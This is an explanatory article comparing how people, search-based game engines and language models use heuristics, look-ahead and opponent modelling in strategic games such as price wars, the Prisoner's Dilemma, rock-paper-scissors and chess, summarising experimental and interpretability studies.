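# Heuristics, foresight and theory of mind in human and machine strategic decisions

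## What are heuristics, foresight and theory of mind in a strategic choice?

A strategic choice is a choice whose result depends on what other decision-makers choose, such as what price a shop should set, which move to play in chess or whether a union should strike. People rarely work such choices out in full. They rely on heuristics, which are rules that reach a decision using only part of the available information or computation. They also use foresight, which means thinking some way into the future, and theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to other people and using these to predict what they will do. Computer programs now make strategic choices too, and they may use different heuristics, look ahead differently, or do well without modelling the other decision-makers.

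### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, Don Ross distinguishes strategic choices from other choices with the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One bridge is safe, rocks sometimes fall on another, and cobras live on the third. The traveller can count the rockfalls and snakebites and choose accordingly, because neither the rocks nor the cobras are trying to guess where he will cross. If a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank, the choice becomes strategic, because she will wait wherever she expects him to cross. He knows this, but she can work out any good reason he finds for choosing a particular bridge.

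Game theory is the mathematics of problems like the fugitive's. In a game, each player assigns every outcome a payoff, a number that is higher the more the player prefers that outcome. Payoffs need not be money or reflect selfish preferences. A strategy is a full plan for what a player would do at every point where they might have to choose. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular set of strategies by the others. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing only their own.

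An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to confess. In Ross's version, both get a payoff of 3 if both keep quiet and 2 if both confess. But each gets a higher payoff by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess. A game can also have several equilibria. Players can reach an equilibrium without thinking, as honey bees and flowers do through evolution, an example Gregory Wheeler gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Equilibrium play is therefore weak evidence of how a player reasoned, or whether it reasoned at all.

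In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player who knows what she wants also knows what her opponent wants. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose, so a player can't infer the other side's payoffs from her own. Pricing, bargaining and diplomacy are mostly general-sum games.

### One price cut, decided three ways

Suppose firm A must decide whether to cut its price. Its rival, firm B, will see any cut and then either match it or keep its own price unchanged.

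| A's move | B's reply | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | none needed | 40 | does not affect the choice |
| Cut | Hold | 60 | 30 |
| Cut | Match | 20 | 20 |

The game is general-sum, because matching leaves both firms worse off than if B had held.

A's managers might follow a simple rule and hold unless A's costs change. Costs have not changed, so A holds and earns 40. To apply this rule, the managers only need to know whether A's costs have changed and don't need any information about B.

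Or they might look one reply ahead. If A cuts, B earns 30 by holding and 20 by matching, so B will hold. The cut is then worth 60 to A, so A cuts. Game theorists call this backward induction. A player starts from the last choice, works out what the player there would do, and uses the result to make the present choice. Researchers measure look-ahead in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so A has looked two plies deep (its own cut and B's reply).

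That calculation assumes that B's payoffs are its earnings. If B's managers care more about market share than this year's profit, they will match the cut, because holding would lose customers to A. The cut then brings A only 20, so A should hold. Theory of mind changes A's decision here, even though the table of earnings stays the same.

A will often be unsure whether B will match a cut. If *p* is the chance that it does, cutting earns A 60(1 − *p*) + 20*p* on average, or 60 − 40*p*, which is more than the 40 from holding only when *p* is below one half. A can estimate *p* by asking what B's managers want or by looking at what B has done before. If B matched three of A's last four cuts, *p* is roughly three quarters and A should hold. An estimate of how another player chooses is called an opponent model, whether or not it includes that player's beliefs and goals. A can rely on the record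 until something changes B's aims, such as a new owner. A firm that understood the reasons for B's past choices then has an advantage.

The example also shows why Nash equilibrium alone is not enough to predict the players' choices. If B wants profit, there are two equilibria. In one, A cuts and B holds. In the other, A holds because B plans to match any cut, and the plan loses B nothing because B never has to act on it. Backward induction rules out the second equilibrium because a profit-seeking B would not carry out the threat. The first is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that every player would choose well at every point, including points that play never reaches. If B wants market share, it would carry out the threat, so only the equilibrium in which A holds remains.

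Even a careful A has reason to doubt. Ross, following the economist Herbert Gintis, notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a player may worry that a rational opponent will make a mistake, that the opponent is not rational, or that she herself has misjudged what the opponent wants. B may also be guessing what A will guess, and so on. Level-k models of reasoning end this regress after a fixed number of steps.

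A firm using the shortcut holds its price, and so does a firm that has correctly worked out that B is after market share. An experimenter who sees only the held price cannot tell them apart. To find out which ability A is using, the experimenter has to change something, such as B's aims, and see whether A's choice changes with it.

### Are shortcuts a weakness?

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early artificial intelligence, proposed replacing the perfectly informed maximiser of economics with an agent that has only the knowledge and computing power of a real organism. He used the term bounded rationality for deciding under limits of time, memory and computation. In his best-known heuristic, satisficing, the decision-maker sets an aspiration level, goes through the options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. If A's managers would be content with 35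 and consider holding first, they accept the 40 it yields and never analyse the cut.

Simon's case rested partly on the difficulty of the problems themselves. Solving chess exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and he saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier. The limits therefore apply to machines as well as people. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, stress that on Simon's view neither the world champion Garry Kasparov nor the computer that beat him could find the optimal sequence of moves.

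From the 1970s, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky led people to associate heuristics with errors in judgement. They gave people problems that can be answered using logic or probability theory and recorded how the responses differed from the correct answers. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a night-time accident says the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Participants had to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly identify 12 as Blue and mistake 17 Green ones for Blue, so the probability is 12 in 29, or about 41%. Several hundred people gave a median answer of 80%, using the witness's accuracy and ignoring how rare Blue cabs are.

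Critics have disputed what such results show. Some argue that the cab problem has no single right answer without a theory of how witnesses testify. Another Kahneman and Tversky task asked people to judge somebody's profession from a short description. When participants in a replication drew the descriptions blindly from an urn, they no longer neglected background frequencies. People do make these errors on the original wordings, but they may not make them when they can see where the numbers come from.

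Gerd Gigerenzer, also a psychologist, goes further and denies that shortcuts must reduce accuracy. His favourite example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities is larger. Someone using the rule goes through the clues in order of how often each has given the right answer, and stops at the first one that separates the two cities, for example, if only one has a team in the top football league. They then choose the city that clue points to and ignore the remaining clues.

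Gigerenzer's group compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many clues at once, across 20 data sets. They fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression, and predicted more accurately. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse. Regression fitted the known data better, but its predictions were worse because, with small samples, it also fitted chance patterns that did not recur. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore ask in which environments a given rule works, rather than claiming that less information is always better.

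This is a good result, though narrower than its slogans suggest. Take-the-best needs the right order of the clues before it can start, and Wheeler, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that the count of 2.4 leaves out the work of finding that order. He also reports that standard machine-learning methods, which the original contests did not include, later did just as well. Guessing a city's population also differs from strategic choice, because the population does not change in response to the guess, while a rival firm may well respond to A's pricing rule once it has noticed it.

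Better strategic evidence comes from a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in the early 1980s, in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. More sophisticated entries did worse. So a simple rule can do well against opponents that react to it, at least in a repeated game.

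Gigerenzer's question is the useful one to ask about firm A. The rule "hold unless costs change" earns 40 every time. That is better than always cutting in a market where rivals match most cuts. Where rivals seldom match, the rule can earn as much as 20 less each time than cutting would, and it would be fair to call it a systematic error in Kahneman and Tversky's sense.

### Two words with two meanings

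Computer scientists use "heuristic" in a sense of their own. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, explains that a chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, because the game has around 10<sup>47</sup> positions. The program therefore stops at some depth and scores the position with a formula called a heuristic evaluation function, which might add up each side's pieces and their freedom to move. This rule of thumb does not account for a capture that is about to happen, so the program must also search ahead.

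In psychology, a heuristic often replaces look-ahead, as the pricing rule did for A. A program instead uses a heuristic evaluation function at the far end of its look-ahead, perhaps after examining an enormous number of positions. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether a chess engine takes shortcuts like a person's from knowing that it "uses heuristics".

"Foresight" can mean look-ahead, which is working out future moves and replies before choosing, or outcome prediction, which is estimating how a real venture or event will turn out. Firm A uses look-ahead when it asks how B will answer a cut. It uses outcome prediction when it estimates that an unanswered cut would bring in 60, a figure that depends on customers, costs and luck. If that estimate is wrong, even perfect look-ahead can lead to a bad decision. A system can have one skill without the other. A chess program, for example,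 looks many moves ahead within fixed rules but cannot predict next year's sales.

### Three kinds of machine

Search-based game engines choose a move by exploring possible continuations and scoring the positions they reach. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, is the famous example. Programmers supply the rules of the game and, in the classic design, write the evaluation function by hand. The search typically uses minimax, which assumes each side picks the move best for itself. Because chess is zero-sum, the engine needs no other assumption about the opponent's goals.

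Self-play learners acquire their judgement by playing against versions of themselves and using the results to adjust a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers change during training. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, when specialists had thought such a win was at least ten years away. AlphaGo also searched, but as Plaat describes, it sampled promising lines of play, whereas minimax programs try to cover every line. Self-play has since produced strong programs for poker and StarCraft, in which players cannot see everything their opponents have.

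Language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions or to reason. Many write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers don't have to build them for a particular game, and they can take in a situation described in ordinary words, including what B's chief executive told the newspapers. Their shortcuts may have two different origins, which Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, call instrumental use and mimetic absorption. In instrumental use, training has favoured a shortcut because it works well when a problem is too big to work through, so the shortcut should appear on hard problems and vanish on easy ones. In mimetic absorption, the model has picked up a human habit from human writing, and the habit can surface even on problems the model could easily solve. Mukherjee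 and Chang found signs of both, but the models they tested are now well out of date, so their distinction remains more useful than their measurements.

These differences limit what a finding about one kind of machine can show about another. Deep Blue's victory is no evidence that a language model can look two plies ahead in a price war, because the language model has no built-in search procedure. A language model's error on the cab problem is no evidence about AlphaGo, which cannot read the problem and did not learn from human prose. Firm A would face a different problem with each kind of machine. Someone would have to enter B's payoffs into a search program, and if they misjudged B's aims, the program would calculate correctly from the wrong payoffs. A self-play learner would become expert at competing against copies of itself, but B may not behave like one. A language model could infer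 from B's public statements that B is pursuing market share, but might still fail to reason from that to the decision to hold.

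## Do machines take the same shortcuts as people?

Thinking has a cost. A manager who spends a week studying a rival can't spend that week on anything else, and a program that searches for longer uses more time and electricity. An agent with limited computation should therefore choose the way of deciding that leaves it best off after it has paid for the thinking. Psychologists call this resource rationality. The agent picks the procedure *h* with the highest value of

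expected payoff from *h* − cost of computing *h*.

Suppose rivals match 60% of price cuts in firm A's market, and A has three ways to decide whether to cut its price. It can hold its price every time. It can check the rival's record, which gives the right forecast 75% of the time. Or it can investigate the rival's aims, which always gives the right forecast.

| Procedure | Average earnings | Cost of deciding | Left over |
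|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Check the record | 43 | 1 | 42 |
| Investigate the rival | 48 | 10 | 38 |

The investigation earns the most before costs because A cuts only when the rival will hold (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48), but it costs more than it adds. Checking the record is best. The investigation would be the best choice if it cost 2 instead of 10, which would leave A with 46, or if the earnings were ten times larger and the costs stayed the same.

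A resource-rational agent drops its shortcuts, such as looking only a few moves ahead, when thinking becomes easy or the stakes become high. Choosing which procedure to use also takes thought, so evolution, experience or training has to settle much of that choice in advance. A machine that computes with little effort should need fewer shortcuts than a person, unless its shortcuts have a cause other than the effort of computing.

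### What people do when a game repeats

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option at random with equal probability. People are bad at this, and one common habit is win-stay lose-shift, repeating a move that has just won and changing one that has just lost. It requires remembering only the last round, but an opponent who notices it can exploit it. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that for 36 of 90 people, the next move depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied. Their rules differed, and some did the opposite of win-stay lose-shift, changing after a win and staying after a loss.

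In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, many people cooperate for as long as the other player does, which is called conditional cooperation. Tit-for-tat is its simplest form. Whether cooperating earns more than defecting depends on how long the game is likely to last. In the version that Zheng and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 65 each and two defectors 35 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 100. If the partner never cooperates again, betrayal therefore gains 35 now and loses 30 in every later round. With a 50% chance of another round after each one, a player can expect one more round, so betrayal earns slightly more. With a 75% chance, she can expect three more and would lose 90, so cooperation is better.

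People seem to respond to the chance of another round without doing the calculation. In Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 study, which Zheng and colleagues used as their human benchmark, cooperation rose from 9% with no chance of another round to 27% at a 50% chance and 38% at a 75% chance.

### The same games with language models

Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on both games. Newer models have since replaced all six. Three of them (o1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1) were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

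In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, rock beating scissors earned 4 points to 0, while the other wins earned 3 to 1. This makes rock more tempting, so in equilibrium players choose paper, which beats rock, half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. People and models both chose the three options about equally. This is weak evidence of bad reasoning, because the published prompt ranked wins, ties and losses without giving the points, and the players had to learn the points from feedback.

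The last result influenced the next move in 63 of 126 model runs, a slightly higher share than among people. But the models' habits were more uniform. After a loss, many models switched more than 60% of the time to the option that would have beaten the opponent's last move, such as playing scissors after losing with rock against paper.

Zheng and colleagues then tested this habit against two simple programs. One usually repeated a winning move, so after winning with paper it tended to play paper again, which loses to scissors. The other usually switched to the move that its winning move beats, so after winning with paper it tended to play rock, which beats scissors. Against the program that repeated winning moves, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead on average, compared with 2.0 for people. Against the program that switched, the models finished 6.4 wins behind, while people finished 6.4 ahead.

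People did well against the switching program partly because they changed how they played. The program usually kept a losing move, so it made sense to repeat a winning move against it, and people did this over 20 percentage points more often than against the other program. The models barely adapted. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, finishing 20 wins behind, so more reasoning did not guarantee that a model would adapt. Each model played only three 50-round matches against each program, so the averages across all six models are more reliable than any single model's result.

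In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models also cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but the pattern differed from people's.

| How the game ends | People cooperating | Models cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| After exactly 1 round | 10% | 16% |
| 0% chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| After exactly 2 rounds | 10% | 21% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27% | 38% |
| After exactly 4 rounds | 21% | 24% |
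| 75% chance of another round | 38% | 38% |

The top two rows describe the same game, since a 0% chance of another round means there will be exactly one. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the rules mentioned the 0% chance. The models also did not cooperate more when the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, a change that makes cooperation worthwhile.

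Zheng and colleagues conclude that models apply human rules more rigidly and respond less to changes in the game. The rock-paper-scissors results support this well, but the Prisoner's Dilemma averages combine models that behaved very differently. With a 0% chance of another round, Claude 3.5 cooperated every time, Claude 3.7 did so 62.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 never did. At the higher chances, cooperation stayed near 100% for Claude 3.5 and below 10% for o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The flat average therefore comes partly from models at opposite extremes and doesn't describe a typical model. The prompt also told the models that they were UCLA undergraduates taking part in research, so some of their choices may imitate a student's.

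Language models were also slow to adapt in another experiment. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered them in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these, including tit-for-tat. But when the experimenters changed the opponent's strategy halfway through a game, the models took longer than people to adjust.

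### Do models have their own styles?

If the models had all copied one set of human habits, they should play roughly alike. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected 31,949 choices from language models in seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, everyone played everyone else, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament. The models knew this chance and the payoffs.

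Here a player who betrays a cooperative partner gains 2 points now but loses 2 in each later round. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, she can expect nine more rounds, so cooperating is worth far more. If the chance is 75%, she can expect only a third of a round, so betrayal is better.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as it should have by this calculation. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance of the game ending was 10%, 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same three settings, and it died out by the third phase in the shortest games. Dying out overstates how badly it did, because its average score per move was 2.17, against 2.21 for Gemini, and the tournament's rules for allotting new copies magnified small differences in score.

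The models' styles also showed in how often they cooperated again after an opponent had just exploited them. In a tournament that added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude did so 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main tournaments only once, but GPT-4o mini was more forgiving than Gemini in every tournament between the newer models.

Even so, the models' average scores placed them only between fourth and ninth out of twelve in the six tournaments with the full set of fixed strategies. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, a short program did best, growing from two copies to seven. It estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and played the best response.

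These styles can differ between models from the same company. GPT-4o mini cooperated persistently, but OpenAI's o1 almost never cooperated in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found differences in cooperation between generations of models as well as between providers. It included matches against fixed strategies, which let researchers compare models without the results depending on which other players survived a tournament.

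### Copied, economical or looked up?

The models may take shortcuts because they copy human writing or because shortcuts save computation, the two origins that Mukherjee and Chang distinguish. The models may also be recalling textbook answers.

Mukherjee and Chang's 2024 experiments provide some good evidence of copying. They used a famous puzzle that describes a woman called Linda who sounds like an activist. People often judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-4 Turbo made no errors in 100 trials when Mukherjee and Chang changed only Linda's name. It made the human error 73% of the time when they wrote new puzzles with other jobs and hobbies, and 96% of the time when they asked who was more likely to have written a paragraph.

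Saving computation can't easily explain this, because the new puzzles were no harder than the old one. A better explanation is that the model had learned both the right answer to the Linda puzzle and the habit that makes people get it wrong. It recalled the answer when it recognised the puzzle and followed the habit when it didn't.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. When asked only for a move, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium.

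Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt one piece at a time. Deleting the statement about the equilibrium, removing the game's name and rescaling the payoffs did not stop the models from cooperating. Replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels did, even though the incentives were the same, so the models were responding to those words.

They also checked which move each successive layer of computation favoured. In the smallest model, which usually defected, about the first three quarters of the layers favoured defection. The probability of cooperation then rose sharply to 95%, before the final layer reduced it to 39%. The largest Llama model had a similar rise, but its final layer reduced the probability only to 82%, and it cooperated. So both models shifted towards cooperation before the final layer, and differed in how far that layer reversed the shift.

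Part of this tendency probably comes from human writing, where "cooperate" usually describes something good. But copying people can't fully explain it, because Claude 3.5 cooperated every time in what was effectively a one-round game, while people cooperated about a tenth of the time. Developers also train models to give agreeable answers, which may make the tendency much stronger than it is in the human data.

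There is also evidence that models take shortcuts to save computation. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the three larger models reason step by step, one defected almost every time and the other two moved most of the way toward always defecting, on average. In a number-guessing game, Mukherjee and Chang found that GPT-4 models often worked through a few steps but fell back on the textbook answer of zero when the task required many. This looks like a way to save computation, although it relied on a remembered answer. Saving computation is also a limited explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 still did poorly at rock-paper-scissors despite extra reasoning.

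### Teo's retrieval hypothesis

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, makes the boldest case for recall. Economists often describe a person's choice as the classical answer, meaning what a fully rational player would do, plus a deviation δ. Teo proposes

human choice = classical answer + δ

model choice = classical answer.

On this view, δ exists because people can't do the full calculation and use fairness, habit or a rough guess instead. A language model was trained on the solutions to the standard games, so it can produce the classical answer without calculating and doesn't need these substitutes. Teo expects a model to show a deviation of its own only in new games, where it has no learned solution to reproduce. Reasoning models do calculate, but Teo argues that they are limited by the computation available to them and the length of text they can handle, and so should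 make different errors from people.

This idea fits some of the evidence. In one-round games, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time, which is the textbook strategy. The idea may also fit the rock-paper-scissors results, since choosing each option a third of the time is the right strategy in the ordinary game. But people did the same thing, presumably without having learned it from a textbook.

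The hypothesis fits the results on cooperation much less well. In single-round games, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and both Claude models cooperated more than people did, so they were further from the classical answer. The three larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment were given the answer in their prompt but did not follow it. Teo expects δ to be close to zero in well-known games like these.

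Teo's own table of evidence has the same problem. Teo says its fifteen studies point in a consistent direction, with models "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people. But cooperating more in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is further from the Nash equilibrium. Two results in the table therefore count against the hypothesis. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, where a classical player would never cooperate. The same model also shared money more fairly than people in a game where a classical player would keep everything.

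The table is also weak evidence for any general claim. Teo says all fifteen studies compare models directly with people, but lists two as having no human participants. Teo also worked largely from abstracts, which seldom gave the size of a difference. Some results in the table do favour Teo's view, such as a study in which models with better reasoning moved closer to the theoretical solution in a bargaining game. But these results support a narrower claim, that some models give the textbook answer in some famous games.

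### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the game.

| Change | Copied human habit | Shortcut that saves computation | Recalled textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a known game | Choices follow what the new words bring to mind | Little change | Choices drift from the textbook answer |
| Invent a new game | Errors resemble people's | Errors increase with difficulty | Errors differ from people's |
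| Allow more reasoning | Little change | The shortcut fades | Little change in known games |

Rewording a game takes little effort, and Teo suggests at least five versions of each. Teo argues that people's deviations should stay stable across versions, while recalled answers should vary. But people are also sensitive to wording, which Teo lists as a possible component of δ. A fair test therefore requires giving every version to people too, rather than assuming their answers would stay the same.

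Researchers already take some precautions against the effect of familiar words on models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) renamed the three options in rock-paper-scissors when models played, because models tend to favour the usual names. People and models played against the same kind of programmed opponent, but each person faced three versions of it and each model faced only one.

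Changing the incentives is a stronger test than changing the words. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) does both with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The experiment raises the matching player's prize for one of the options. In equilibrium, she still chooses each option half the time, even though the obvious response is to choose the one with the bigger prize more often. Her opponent chooses that option less often. A model that has learned only the rule "choose each half the time" will look correct in her role and wrong in the opponent's. The experiment also offers models a randomising tool, which can help distinguish a failure to find the right probabilities from a failure to randomise according to them.

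Extra reasoning is harder to interpret because a model can use it to recall as well as to calculate. In its written rationale for one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest games, Gemini calculated the game's expected length as four rounds, when the correct answer was 1.33. It then cited tit-for-tat's success in past tournaments and cooperated. Either the miscalculation or the remembered tournament results could have tipped the choice.

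New games avoid much of this problem. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) started from a game in which players request an amount of money and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. Manning and Horton varied the range of choices, the bonus and the way the money was divided, and combined these variations into 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. Hardly any of these games can have appeared in a model's training text.

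GPT-4o with no special instructions predicted people's choices relatively poorly. Manning and Horton instructed other versions to reason to different depths, in proportions fitted to earlier human data. In the average game, these versions gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. This counts somewhat against the idea that models simply absorb human habits and carry them into any new situation, though it shows that the right instructions can make their play more human-like.

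The same games could test Teo's hypothesis if a researcher measured how far the uninstructed model's choices fall from each game's equilibrium and compared those errors with people's. If both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, recall could not explain the match, because the games would have no textbook answer. If the model's errors grew as the games required more steps and shrank when it had more room to reason, that would suggest it uses a shortcut to save computation.

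## How many moves ahead do people, game engines and language models look?

The number of possible lines of play grows quickly with each move a player looks ahead. On a board of 36 squares where two players take turns filling any empty square, the first player has 36 moves to consider, or 1,260 lines of play if she includes each possible reply. A full search four plies deep covers about 1.4 million. So people and programs have to stop at some depth and rely on a heuristic. They can also save effort by considering fewer first moves. Many language models seem to look far ahead but then choose a move as if they had not.

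### Minimax search

Suppose a player in a zero-sum game must choose between moves *a* and *b*. Higher numbers are better for her.

| Move | How the position looks straight after it | Where the opponent's two replies lead |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 5 | −4 or 6 |
| *b* | 3 | 2 or 4 |

A myopic player judges each move by the position it leads to at once, so she picks *a*. A player who searches one ply further asks how the opponent will reply. The opponent does best by leaving her with the lower number, so *a* really leads to −4 and *b* to 2, and she picks *b*. In symbols, the position is worth

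max(min(−4, 6), min(2, 4)) = max(−4, 2) = 2.

Minimax applies backward induction to the scores at the end of the search. The program takes the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own, and these two rules work at any depth. Computer scientists call this process backing up the values.

Minimax assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. If he instead picks the wrong one with probability *q*, whichever move she makes, then *a* is worth 10*q* − 4 on average and *b* is worth 2 + 2*q*. Move *a* is therefore better only if he errs more than three quarters of the time. In this example minimax chooses *b*, which is the better move against all but very weak opponents. This helps explain how an engine can win without knowing anything about the person it is playing.

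Plaat explains that minimax programs try every move because one that looks harmless may lead to an attack several moves later. But they can often skip some of the opponent's replies. Suppose the program has already found that *b* is worth 2, and the first reply it examines to *a* leads to −4. The opponent can hold *a* to −4 or less, so *a* is worse than *b* whatever the other reply leads to, and the program can skip that reply. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer that minimax gives, and the program can use the time it saves to search deeper.

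Deep Blue and early versions of Stockfish, now one of the strongest chess engines, both searched this way. They were limited by their handwritten evaluation functions, which could contain only the chess knowledge their designers could put into a formula.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero combine search with learning

Minimax did badly at Go, which offers far more moves than chess and has no simple equivalent of counting pieces. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, did much better by following only a sample of the possible lines. It repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves it has seldom tried. At the end of each line, it adds a new position to its search tree, estimates who is winning there, and updates the average score of every move along the way.

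In the small tree above, the search would soon find the opponent's strong reply to *a* and follow it more often. If nine visits out of ten followed that reply, the average for *a* would be −3 and the program would already prefer *b*. It makes the same choice as minimax without having to search the whole tree.

AlphaGo added neural networks that suggest promising moves and judge positions. Its successor, AlphaZero, starts with only the rules. For any position, its network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses the probabilities to decide which lines to explore and the estimates to score them. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured and its estimates towards the results of the games. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better examples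 for training the network.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Modern Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search but now evaluates positions with a small neural network.

A good evaluation can make up for a small search. The chess engine in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) searches five plies deep but keeps only the three most promising moves at each position, so it examines at most 364 positions before it moves. In fast games against Stockfish set to various strengths, it earned a rating above 2500, which is about grandmaster level for humans, though engine and human ratings are not strictly comparable. Searching deeper raised its rating steadily. Keeping five moves at each position instead of three added little, presumably because the engine's network usually ranked the best move in its top three.

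### Can a network look ahead without searching?

AlphaZero's training transfers some of what the search finds into the network. The network might store this as many patterns, such as "a knight attacking two pieces is usually good", or it might have learned to work through future moves internally.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's network with the search switched off. The network then takes one position as input and gives a probability for each move in a single pass of computation. It still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

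The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a best line at least three plies long. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller network did not, because these were the least likely to be solvable from simple patterns. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, then checkmates with a rook, so the knight move makes sense only to a player who has foreseen the rook move.

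Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on puzzles and replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered version of the position. If this damages the network's answer, the answer must depend on something those numbers held. In one of the middle layers, replacing the numbers for the square where the third ply would land cut the odds of the right move, on average, by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most damaging one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

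They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the third ply back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this part to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, seriously harmed the network's performance in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program could identify the third ply with 92% accuracy from only some of the network's internal numbers.

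This is good evidence that the network represents the move it will make after the opponent's reply (the third ply) and uses it to choose the present move. The evidence covers only hard puzzles that the network had solved, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the square of the first move, so the network may have a specialised way of handling sacrifices. The square of the opponent's reply mattered much less than the square of the third ply. The reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles, but a search program would still have had to represent it.

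Later work suggests the network can look further than three plies. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how far it looks varies greatly with the position.

A network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had been overridden. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", where a prior is a preference for certain moves that the network picked up in training.

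### How far people look

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether strong chess players see further ahead or recognise good moves more quickly. Chess is too complicated to settle this easily, because nobody has a model that predicts an individual player's moves well. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a simpler game, four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four pieces wins.

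The researchers could not observe people's thoughts, so they fitted a search program to people's moves. The program scores a board by counting patterns such as three in a row. It explores the most promising lines of play first, drops those that look poor, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as a distracted person might. The researchers adjusted the program's settings for each player to predict that player's moves as well as possible. They then used the length of the best line in the program's search tree as a measure of how far ahead the player looked.

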